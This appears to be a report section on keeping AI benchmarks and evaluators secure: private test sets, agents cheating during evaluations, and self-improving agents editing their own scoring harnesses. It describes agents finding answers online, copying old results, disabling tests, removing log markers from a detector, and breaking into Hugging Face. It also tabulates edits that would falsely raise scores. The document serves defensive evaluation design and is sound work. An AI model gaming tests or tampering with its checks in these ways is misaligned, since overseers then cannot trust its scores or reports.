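A company may refuse to share its model with a benchmark owner who also refuses to share the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a 2024 system for this situation, called TRUCE. The two sides can either trust the dataset owner to run the model or put the model and the questions together in a secure computing environment.

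Such an environment can use trusted hardware, a processor with a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. The evaluation then works roughly as follows:

1. The processor loads the evaluation program into the protected memory and signs a statement identifying it.
2. The developer and the benchmark owner each check that this is the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the model and the owner sends the questions, both encrypted so that only this program can read them.
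4. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

Both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, because a flaw in the processor could expose the model and the questions. Cryptographic methods that compute directly on encrypted data can remove the need for this trust, but they are far too slow for routine tests of large language models.

Neither approach protects against a bad benchmark. If the program releases only a score, the developer can't check the answer key for errors, and the owner can't look at the model's answers to find out why it failed. For this reason, TRUCE includes a procedure for auditing the dataset.

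### Publishing questions in a form that resists training

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the whole benchmark in a form that a model can answer but, they argue, can't learn from. Their proposal relies on how language models process text. As a model reads a question, each of its layers stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. To write an answer, the model needs these stored numbers and one more internal result for the last token, but it no longer needs the question's words.

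The researchers would run each question through an "anchor" model and publish the numbers it stores to represent the question, along with the correct answer in plain text. The release would leave out the question's tokens, which ordinary training needs. Since every model represents text differently, a developer would first have to translate the numbers into its own model's format. The researchers suggest calculating this translation from the two models' weights.

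The storage required is manageable. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the stored numbers for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, but earlier work suggests that keeping only 0.7% of them, about 350 megabytes, does little harm. The method would not work for many tests of agents, because what an agent reads next depends on what it has just done.

Al-Lawati and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal, and it seems to have two weaknesses. A developer could train a model to produce the published answers from the stored numbers, without ever seeing the questions' text. And if the numbers contain enough information to answer a question, anyone with the anchor model could probably prompt it to repeat the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can reconstruct text from such numbers in some models, although they find the known attacks much less effective on newer designs.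 They suggest keeping the anchor model's weights private in sensitive cases, but the translation to other models depends on those weights.

### Who can see FrontierMath, and who checks it

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch has published 12 of the 338 problems. OpenAI supports the project, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In January 2025, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems, and reported an unwritten agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

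The agreement marks the data as off limits but does not block access to it. The holdout protects the solutions better, but OpenAI can still read the problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch can compare a model's scores on the holdout and on the other problems, but this would reveal only a large advantage, because a score near 50% on the holdout's 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 points.

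Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it released a new version that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The oldest version dates from November 2024, so some errors may have gone unnoticed for a year and a half.

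These errors affected scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier case from January 2026, in which a grading fault in one problem caused Epoch to reject correct solutions from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The set has about 50 problems, so each is worth about 2 percentage points. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's announcements, reports that the June corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics each could do.

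Public access might have exposed the errors sooner, but it did not prevent serious faults in SWE-bench Verified or in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. It did let OpenAI audit SWE-bench Pro, which another company had made. Outsiders can't audit the 326 private FrontierMath problems without Epoch's permission.

### Agents that find the answers during the test

A model never trained on a private test may still find its answers during the evaluation if it has internet access or can open files. Hamin and Edelman describe such cases in a 2025 account for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI used language models to search its old evaluation records for cheating, and people then checked each successful case. CAISI defines cheating as any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, even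 if the model breaks no explicit rule.

| Benchmark | What the agent should have done | What some agents did | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | hack a system to find a secret text | found the text or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repair a bug | looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repair a bug | disabled a check to pass the tests | 0.2% |
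| CVE-Bench, internal version | attack a server through a known weakness | crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to send a request that would put the server into an infinite loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, and the grader counted the resulting crash as a success. Hiding the answers from GPT-4o would not have prevented this, because it didn't need them.

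Agents can sometimes find answers even without internet access. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret text at least once, and none succeeded.

More recent models still try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. In the institute's cyber evaluations, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates can't be compared with CAISI's, which count successes. The UK institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and it attributes much of the behaviour to how developers trained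 the models.

Online answers can also raise scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests. A paper from the company Scale AI reports that blocking models' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15% on the roughly 3% of questions whose answers the models had been finding there. CAISI's *Background* cites the 15% drop, but the effect on the overall score was much smaller.

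CAISI now runs coding evaluations without internet access, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In cyber evaluations, agents can install software and visit a short list of approved websites. They need some outside help because human experts also consult documentation and online tools, and a test without them could underestimate what an agent can do. CAISI also removes files that reveal solutions, states its rules more clearly in the prompt, and recommends checking the records for violations.

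### A test case that no honest agent could pass

The answers may also be in an agent's own workspace. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed legal contracts and computer code while another program repeatedly improved their instructions. In early runs, the agents could open files, and their workspace still contained the results of previous evaluations. Some agents listed the files, opened the old results and copied the expected answer to the current case. One wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact text it had found.

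These agents scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, and a mistake in the answer key revealed that they had cheated. For one case, the key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so an honest agent could get at most 46 cases right.

Wahi then removed the old results and ran the same agent instructions in a closed environment without tools. The score fell to 68.1%, or 32 of the 47 cases. On five other sets of cases, agents scored 100% when they could read the answers. When they couldn't, scores across all six sets ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Losing the answers may not explain the whole drop, because the agents also lost their tools, which some instructions had told them to use. Wahi worked alone on internal systems that other researchers can't examine, and most of the scores come from a single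 run. Still, the copied answers and the agent's own explanation leave little doubt that it used the old results.

Wahi now plants impossible cases. Any agent that passes one triggers an investigation before anyone accepts its score. This can reveal a leak that the evaluator hadn't thought of, and it requires only one extra case. The check fails if the agent recognises the impossible case and deliberately gets it wrong. The evaluator also has to keep the case out of the development set, because an improvement loop that studies its failures could otherwise learn the absurd answer without any leak.

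Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic have used the same idea to measure cheating directly. According to CAISI, they built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. They also found that more capable models generally cheated more often, a pattern the UK institute did not find.

Moving the answers out of the workspace protects them only if the agent can't break into the systems where they are stored, including those of any outside company that holds a copy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed the attack mainly to the agents' interest in how the scorer worked.

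### The case for open benchmarks

Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that private testing makes independent verification harder, limits how often developers can test, and puts open-source projects at a disadvantage because of its cost. ARC Prize's rules partly support the last point. For its verified leaderboard, ARC Prize tests selected open-source models and commercial services that earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that successful companies face commercial pressure to build models that do well beyond the benchmark. It publishes one run per model, spending at most $10,000 on it. Smaller developers can use a community leaderboard, where ARC Prize doesn't normally verify scores.

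Owners can make up for some of this by publishing everything except the questions. The foundation releases its testing code and the models' outputs on public tasks, so outsiders can at least repeat that part. CAISI suggests publishing full records for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. Such records can be useful long after a test. When people discovered that agents on SWE-bench could find fixes in a project's version history, they used the published records to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

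Independent error-checking is harder to replace, as FrontierMath shows. An owner can hire auditors or use AI models to look for mistakes, but each new reviewer has to see the questions, and using a commercial model sends them to another company's servers.

Critics also worry about conflicts of interest, since the owner of a private benchmark may take money from the companies whose models it tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which accepts donations from AI companies, says it names all its donors, gives them no access to private tasks, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about any company in which they have a personal interest. Three outside academics review its methods but not every result. These rules would make favouritism harder, but readers still have to trust the foundation's report of any particular score.

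An open benchmark avoids that problem, but it lets developers train on the questions. An owner can get some of the benefits of both by publishing each private set when a new one replaces it. Outsiders could then check the answer key and rerun the old models, though by then people would already have relied on the scores.

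## Keeping the evaluator where the system cannot change it

Hiding the answers does not protect a score if the agent can edit the code that reports it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a mostly harmless harness edit with two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. An agent could write those lines without seeing a test question.

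Agents that rewrite their own software can often change their evaluator, because the harness may contain the code that runs the tests, records the results and decides which version to keep. Altering the scoring function can do lasting damage, because if the loop keeps the altered version, later versions inherit the function and every comparison between them depends on it.

### What to freeze

Freezing the evaluator before a run prevents anything inside the improvement loop from changing it. The scoring script is the obvious part to freeze, but the score also depends on several others. For each part, the table gives an edit that would raise a bug-fixing agent's score without making it better at fixing bugs.

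| Part of the evaluator | Edit that raises the score |
|---|---|
| Scoring code | count a crashed test as a pass |
| Tests | delete an assertion that fails |
| Answer key | replace the expected output with the agent's own |
| Task list and splits | drop the hardest tasks, or swap in development tasks |
| Random seeds | try fifty seeds and report the luckiest |
| Budgets | allow more time or more attempts per task |
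| Acceptance rule | compare the new version with a weak old one |
| Logs | delete failed runs before anyone averages them |

Some of these edits look like ordinary maintenance. A developer may have a good reason to drop a broken task or extend a time limit that is too short. But an agent that gains from the change is badly placed to decide whether the reason is good enough.

An agent can tune its work to a fixed random seed, as happened in the walking task from *EdgeBench*. The evaluator can instead draw a list of seeds before the run, hide it from the agent, and use the same list for every version it compares.

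The freeze also has to cover the software the evaluator relies on. If the scoring script loads a mathematics library from a folder the agent can edit, the agent can change the result without touching the script.

### Principles from computer security

Computer scientists worked out many of the relevant rules in the 1970s, when many people shared one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, several of which apply directly to evaluators.

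Under least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires. A bug-fixing agent has to write to its own harness but not to the answer key. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless someone has granted it, so a forgotten file stays inaccessible. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including those that take an unusual route. Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users, because an agent and an evaluator that share a temporary folder can affect each other through it.

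Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend an open design, in which security depends on secret keys rather than a secret mechanism. A benchmark's owner can therefore publish the scoring code and access rules while hiding the test questions and answers. Outsiders can then check the scoring for mistakes.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) presents a model for preventing unauthorised changes, which ranks programs and data by how far people can trust them. In the strict version, a program can't write to anything ranked above it or read anything ranked below it. The write rule prevents an agent from altering a higher-ranked evaluator. The read rule is meant to stop bad data from corrupting a trusted program, but an evaluator can't follow it fully because it has to read the agent's work to score it.

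A practical compromise is to accept the agent's work only in a narrow form. If a scoring script loads the agent's solution as a module, the solution runs inside the scoring process with all of the script's permissions and can replace the function that compares answers. If the solution runs in a separate sandbox and the script receives only a list of numbers, the numbers may be wrong, but they can't change how the script scores them.

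Biba's model keeps nothing secret, so an answer key also needs a restriction on reading.

"Do not edit the tests" is only a label when it appears in a prompt, but it becomes a structural protection if a program beyond the agent's reach rejects every patch that touches the test folder. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) uses both kinds of separation. Its held-out tasks sit outside the agent's workspace, and a separate framework scores each saved version after the run. But only an instruction protects the fixed parts of the agent's own instruction file from its edits. A script outside the workspace could protect them structurally by restoring them from a master copy before every session.

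### Enforcing the freeze

The team in the earlier example, whose agent rewrote its harness every night, could protect its evaluator in six steps:

1. Run the evaluator as a separate process under its own user account. The operating system then stops the agent from editing the evaluator's files or memory. This fails if the agent has administrator rights, or if the evaluator runs the agent's code under its own account.
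2. Put the scoring code, tests and task list on read-only storage, so that a mistake in the file permissions doesn't let the agent overwrite them. The agent could still make an altered copy and change the setting that tells the evaluator which copy to load, so that setting has to be read-only too.
3. Record a hash of each evaluator file before the run, and store it where the agent can't write. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different one. Comparing hashes reveals an edit but doesn't prevent it. It also misses an edit that the agent reverses before the check, and any file that isn't on the list.
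4. Rebuild the whole evaluation environment from a clean copy before scoring. This removes altered files, planted libraries and programs still running in the background. It does nothing about an attack inside the submission itself, which starts when the evaluator runs it.
5. Have the evaluator write every result to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. The agent then can't erase the record of its failures. The log preserves false entries just as well as true ones, so the agent must not be able to write scores to it.
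6. Change the evaluator only between runs, have someone outside the loop make the change, and rescore the earlier versions. Otherwise, repairing three broken tasks out of 100 could make the next version look three points better. This stops the agent from moving its own target, but the person in charge can still make a mistake or accept a bad suggestion from the agent.

The steps complement each other. A hash check warns the team that the agent tampered with the old files, and a clean copy lets the team still get a correct score instead of a spoiled run.

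Wahi applied a similar division of power to an entire improvement loop. One language model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the target agent's prompt, and a third grades the draft. None of the three has tools or can apply a change. A separate coordinator runs the tests and applies approved drafts, after fixed checks that the grading model can't override. In about fifty rounds, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Three of those would have instructed the target agent to read files or run commands, and a grading model working as intended might have approved them as helpful advice.

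### Who can read, write and see scores

Write restrictions are only half of the design. Suppose the team now divides 300 bug-fixing tasks equally among a development set, a selection set and a final holdout, and gives the agent a collection of old repairs as training data. The table shows what the agent that proposes rewrites can do.

| Item | Read | Write | Scores the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
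| Training data | yes | yes, in its own copy | any it computes |
| Development set | yes, including the tests | no | all scores and failure records |
| Selection set | no | no | accepted or rejected |
| Final holdout | no | no | none |
| Evaluator | scoring code only | no | none |
| Log | entries on development tasks | no, the evaluator adds entries | nothing further |

The row for the log is easy to get wrong. An agent with access to the full log could look up the selection scores that the team meant to withhold, so giving it only yes-or-no feedback would no longer limit what it learns about them.

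The table describes the agent that edits the harness, but the new harness also has to read the selection tasks while the evaluator tests it. A harness with a long-term memory could save those tasks, and the agent could study them the following night. The evaluator can prevent this by running each task in a fresh container that connects only to the language model. After each task, it keeps the proposed repair and deletes everything else.

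The team also needs to control when it uses the final holdout, because the holdout becomes a selection set if the team runs it halfway through and then restarts the agent with new settings. To guard against this, the team can block the evaluator from scoring the holdout until someone has ended the run, and log every use.

### A controlled test of the locks

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two safeguards separately and together. Their agents edited code that trains a model to predict credit risk, classify images or judge the tone of film reviews. One safeguard was to score the model with a clean copy of the evaluator from outside the workspace. The other was to block the training code from reading test data.

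In every run, a scripted attacker tried to alter the evaluator and read the test data. With neither lock in place (a clean evaluator or a block on reading the test data), both attacks always worked. With only the clean evaluator, the attacker could still read the test data, and with only the read block, it could still alter the score. Both attacks failed only when both locks were on. The design almost guarantees this pattern, so the experiment mainly confirms that the locks worked as intended and that neither can replace the other.

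Language model agents edited the evaluator in about half of their runs, without being instructed to cheat. None tried to read the test data. When the researchers scored with a clean copy of the evaluator, the edits had no effect on the result.

The 50% rate is weak evidence about other agents. Atinafu and Cohen used two small chat models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and ran each with two agent designs. Both models had the same rate, which might mean that one design nearly always edited the evaluator and the other hardly ever did. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any edit to the evaluation code as an attempt, regardless of the reason.

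Clean scoring increased the typical running time by 25% to 31%. With a control agent that made no edits, the two locks together added only about 2%. The read block monitors file access within one process, so it can miss a read by another program that the training code starts. Complete mediation would rule out this gap. A separate user account would close it, since the operating system applies the same permissions to both programs.

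### Self-improving agents that altered their own checks

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming benchmarks. The system archives working versions and picks which to rewrite next, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not edit the code that maintains the archive and picks the versions, so part of the evaluator stayed fixed.

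That did not prevent interference with another check. The system's developers reported that when they asked it to reduce false claims of having used a tool, one version removed the log markers that their detector relied on. The detector then found fewer false claims, although the agent had not solved the problem. Freezing the detector's code would not have helped, because the detector used records that the agent's own code produced. An evaluator has to collect its own evidence, for example by having the sandbox record each use of a tool.

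Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of tampering in the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering by what the edited code does and which obligation the edit breaks. The code may run a version, score it, select versions, record results or pass material to later rounds. Three of the seven obligations are that a score must measure what it is reported to measure, a record must match what happened, and no required item may be missing. Overwriting a computed accuracy with 1.0, for example, breaks the obligation to record results truthfully.

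To choose an automatic auditor, Wang and colleagues had a language model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. They then audited the five systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that had caught 74.9% of the edits that broke an obligation and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They report the following rates.

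| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings still in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. ADAS's records don't show which version descended from which. ScientistOne automates research and does not rewrite its own harness, but its agents edit the workspaces where they do their tasks.

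A rate of 63.1% does not mean that the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated in most rounds. The definition of tampering ignores the agent's intent and whether the edit raised its score, so an accidental bug that leaves results out of a log can count. False alarms are also likely to be common, because a round can contain many edits. If a round had ten harmless edits that looked as suspicious as the planted ones, and the auditor judged each independently, it would wrongly flag at least one in about 48% of such rounds. Most ordinary edits probably look less suspicious. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real cases. The researchers checked a sample of its findings by hand, but the rates in the table come from the model alone.

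The findings on persistence matter more for designing a freeze. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. An early change to the scoring or logging code can therefore affect nearly every later comparison, and a check at the end of the run would be too late to prevent that.

In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned scoring, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine 30% concerned record-keeping. Locking only the scoring script would have left much of the code involved open to change.

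### AIDE² and a private grade

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, comes closer to the arrangement in the access table. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one final solution per task. The evaluator scores these solutions on private data, and the agent's grade is the average of those scores.

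In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. The outer agent can change how the inner agent searches, remembers and chooses between its solutions, but not the rule for comparing agents or the budget for each task, so a rewrite can't get a higher grade by using a larger budget.

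In an eight-day run, the rule accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a better public score than the current best. A loop that selected by public score could have accepted many of them.

The private grade is still a selection score, so some of the rise is probably luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that, if errors are independent, such a rule accepts an average of 4.2 of 99 proposals even when none is better or worse than the starting system. Under the same assumptions, a run would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. Srikanth and colleagues' two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over the three runs was 4.3.

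So the number of accepted rewrites is not evidence of progress by itself. The comparison is a little unfair to AIDE², because some of its rewrites crashed and others were clearly worse, which left fewer that could be accepted by luck. Even so, evidence of real improvement has to come from tests that were not used in the selection.

Srikanth and colleagues ran four of these, and the table gives the results with standard errors. Each benchmark has its own scale, and higher scores are better on all of them.

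| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

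The final agent beat the original on all four, and on the first three the margins were too large to be explained by chance. The weather result comes from three attempts at one task, but it is notable because the selection tasks included nothing like it. The final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is convincing on ALE-Bench but too small to be sure of on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. An intermediate version did slightly better than the final one on two of the benchmarks, so a higher grade did not always mean better performance elsewhere.

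In another test, agents rewrote small programs for graphics chips to run faster. The agents saw only how fast each program ran alone. The researchers then used the programs to train real models, and counted a result as reward hacking if the program crashed or less than half of the apparent speedup remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. The rate for the engineers' agent was 39%.

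That is a fall from 21 to 12 of the 38 cases, compared with 15 for the engineers' agent. The fall may well be real, but a difference of three cases is too small to show that the final agent is more honest than the engineers' one. The measure also counts programs that, without cheating, were fast in isolation but slow in use. It isn't clear which rewrite caused the change. One candidate is a label that the loop itself added to every prompt for writing code, reminding the agent that a private test would score the solution and that general approaches were better.

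AIDE² may have had some influence over its evaluator. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case fail if any one of them crashed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the bug instead of exploiting it. But the repair implies that the agent's code could affect how the private scorer ran, and a harmful patch might have worked the same way. The repair itself could also have raised the agent's score without improving its solutions, in which case earlier versions needed to be rescored with the repaired script.

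Weco built the system, chose the outside benchmarks, ran all the tests, and compared the new agent mainly with its own commercial agent. Independent researchers would need to repeat the tests to rule out choices that happened to favour the new agent.

### What a freeze costs

Freezing an evaluator also preserves its mistakes. One of Wahi's loops tuned a language model that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. A rewrite replaced the whole marking guide with a placeholder, and the model stopped giving ratings in the expected form. The scoring program recorded a 3 whenever it could not read the model's output, so every rating became a 3. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the model's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken version. A freeze would have kept the rule that turned unreadable output into 3s. Under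 the principle of fail-safe defaults, applied to scores, the program should have rejected any version whose output it could not read.

A wrong answer key can do more harm. In another of Wahi's projects, a fault in the data import marked some contracts as acceptable although human reviewers had objected to them. One contract lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported this, but the evaluator marked the report as an error, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

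Fresh tasks don't correct a bias in the scoring. Chen and colleagues show this with a simple formula. Let b be the amount by which the scorer used during development overrates a system, and let λ be the share of that bias in the final test's scorer. On average,

measured gain − true gain = λ × (b for the final system − b for the original system)

Wahi's optimiser found that one judge favoured explanations with certain stock phrases and added those phrases to every answer. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. If the same judge scored a final holdout, λ would be 1 and the holdout score would include all 57 points of false gain. With a scorer unaffected by the phrases, λ would be 0 and there would be no gain. The final test therefore needs a different scorer as well as new tasks, and the two scorers should not share the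 same weaknesses.

Some researchers let the system revise its evaluator during the run. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changes its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of these report no fixed outside standard for the changes. A score of 80% under one judge can't be compared with 70% under an earlier one, so rising scores might show only that the judge became more lenient. One system in the survey, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, tests each replacement judge against fixed human labels or objective results. This makes the judges comparable, but comparing the system's scores still requires recalculating them under a single judge.

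Even a frozen acceptance rule has a theoretical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an automatic rule that always reaches a decision about a proposed program. Suppose the program runs a copy of the rule on itself. It then behaves badly if the answer is "accept" and well if the answer is "reject", so the rule is wrong either way. A rule that rejects everything never accepts a bad program, but it also blocks every improvement.

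This is consistent with the guarantee behind REUSE, which concerns average performance on tasks from one source and assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test and in use. Without that assumption, a program that can tell whether it has been accepted can do well in the test and badly afterwards, even if it cannot write to the evaluator.

The resources needed to correct a frozen evaluator depend mostly on how much must be rescored. Srikanth and colleagues note that testing a candidate in AIDE² takes far more resources than proposing it. Rescoring all 100 versions after a repair would therefore take nearly as many resources as the original run. Rescoring only the original agent and the seven accepted rewrites would take far fewer and would be enough to correct the published progress curve, but it would not recover a good rewrite that the faulty evaluator had rejected.
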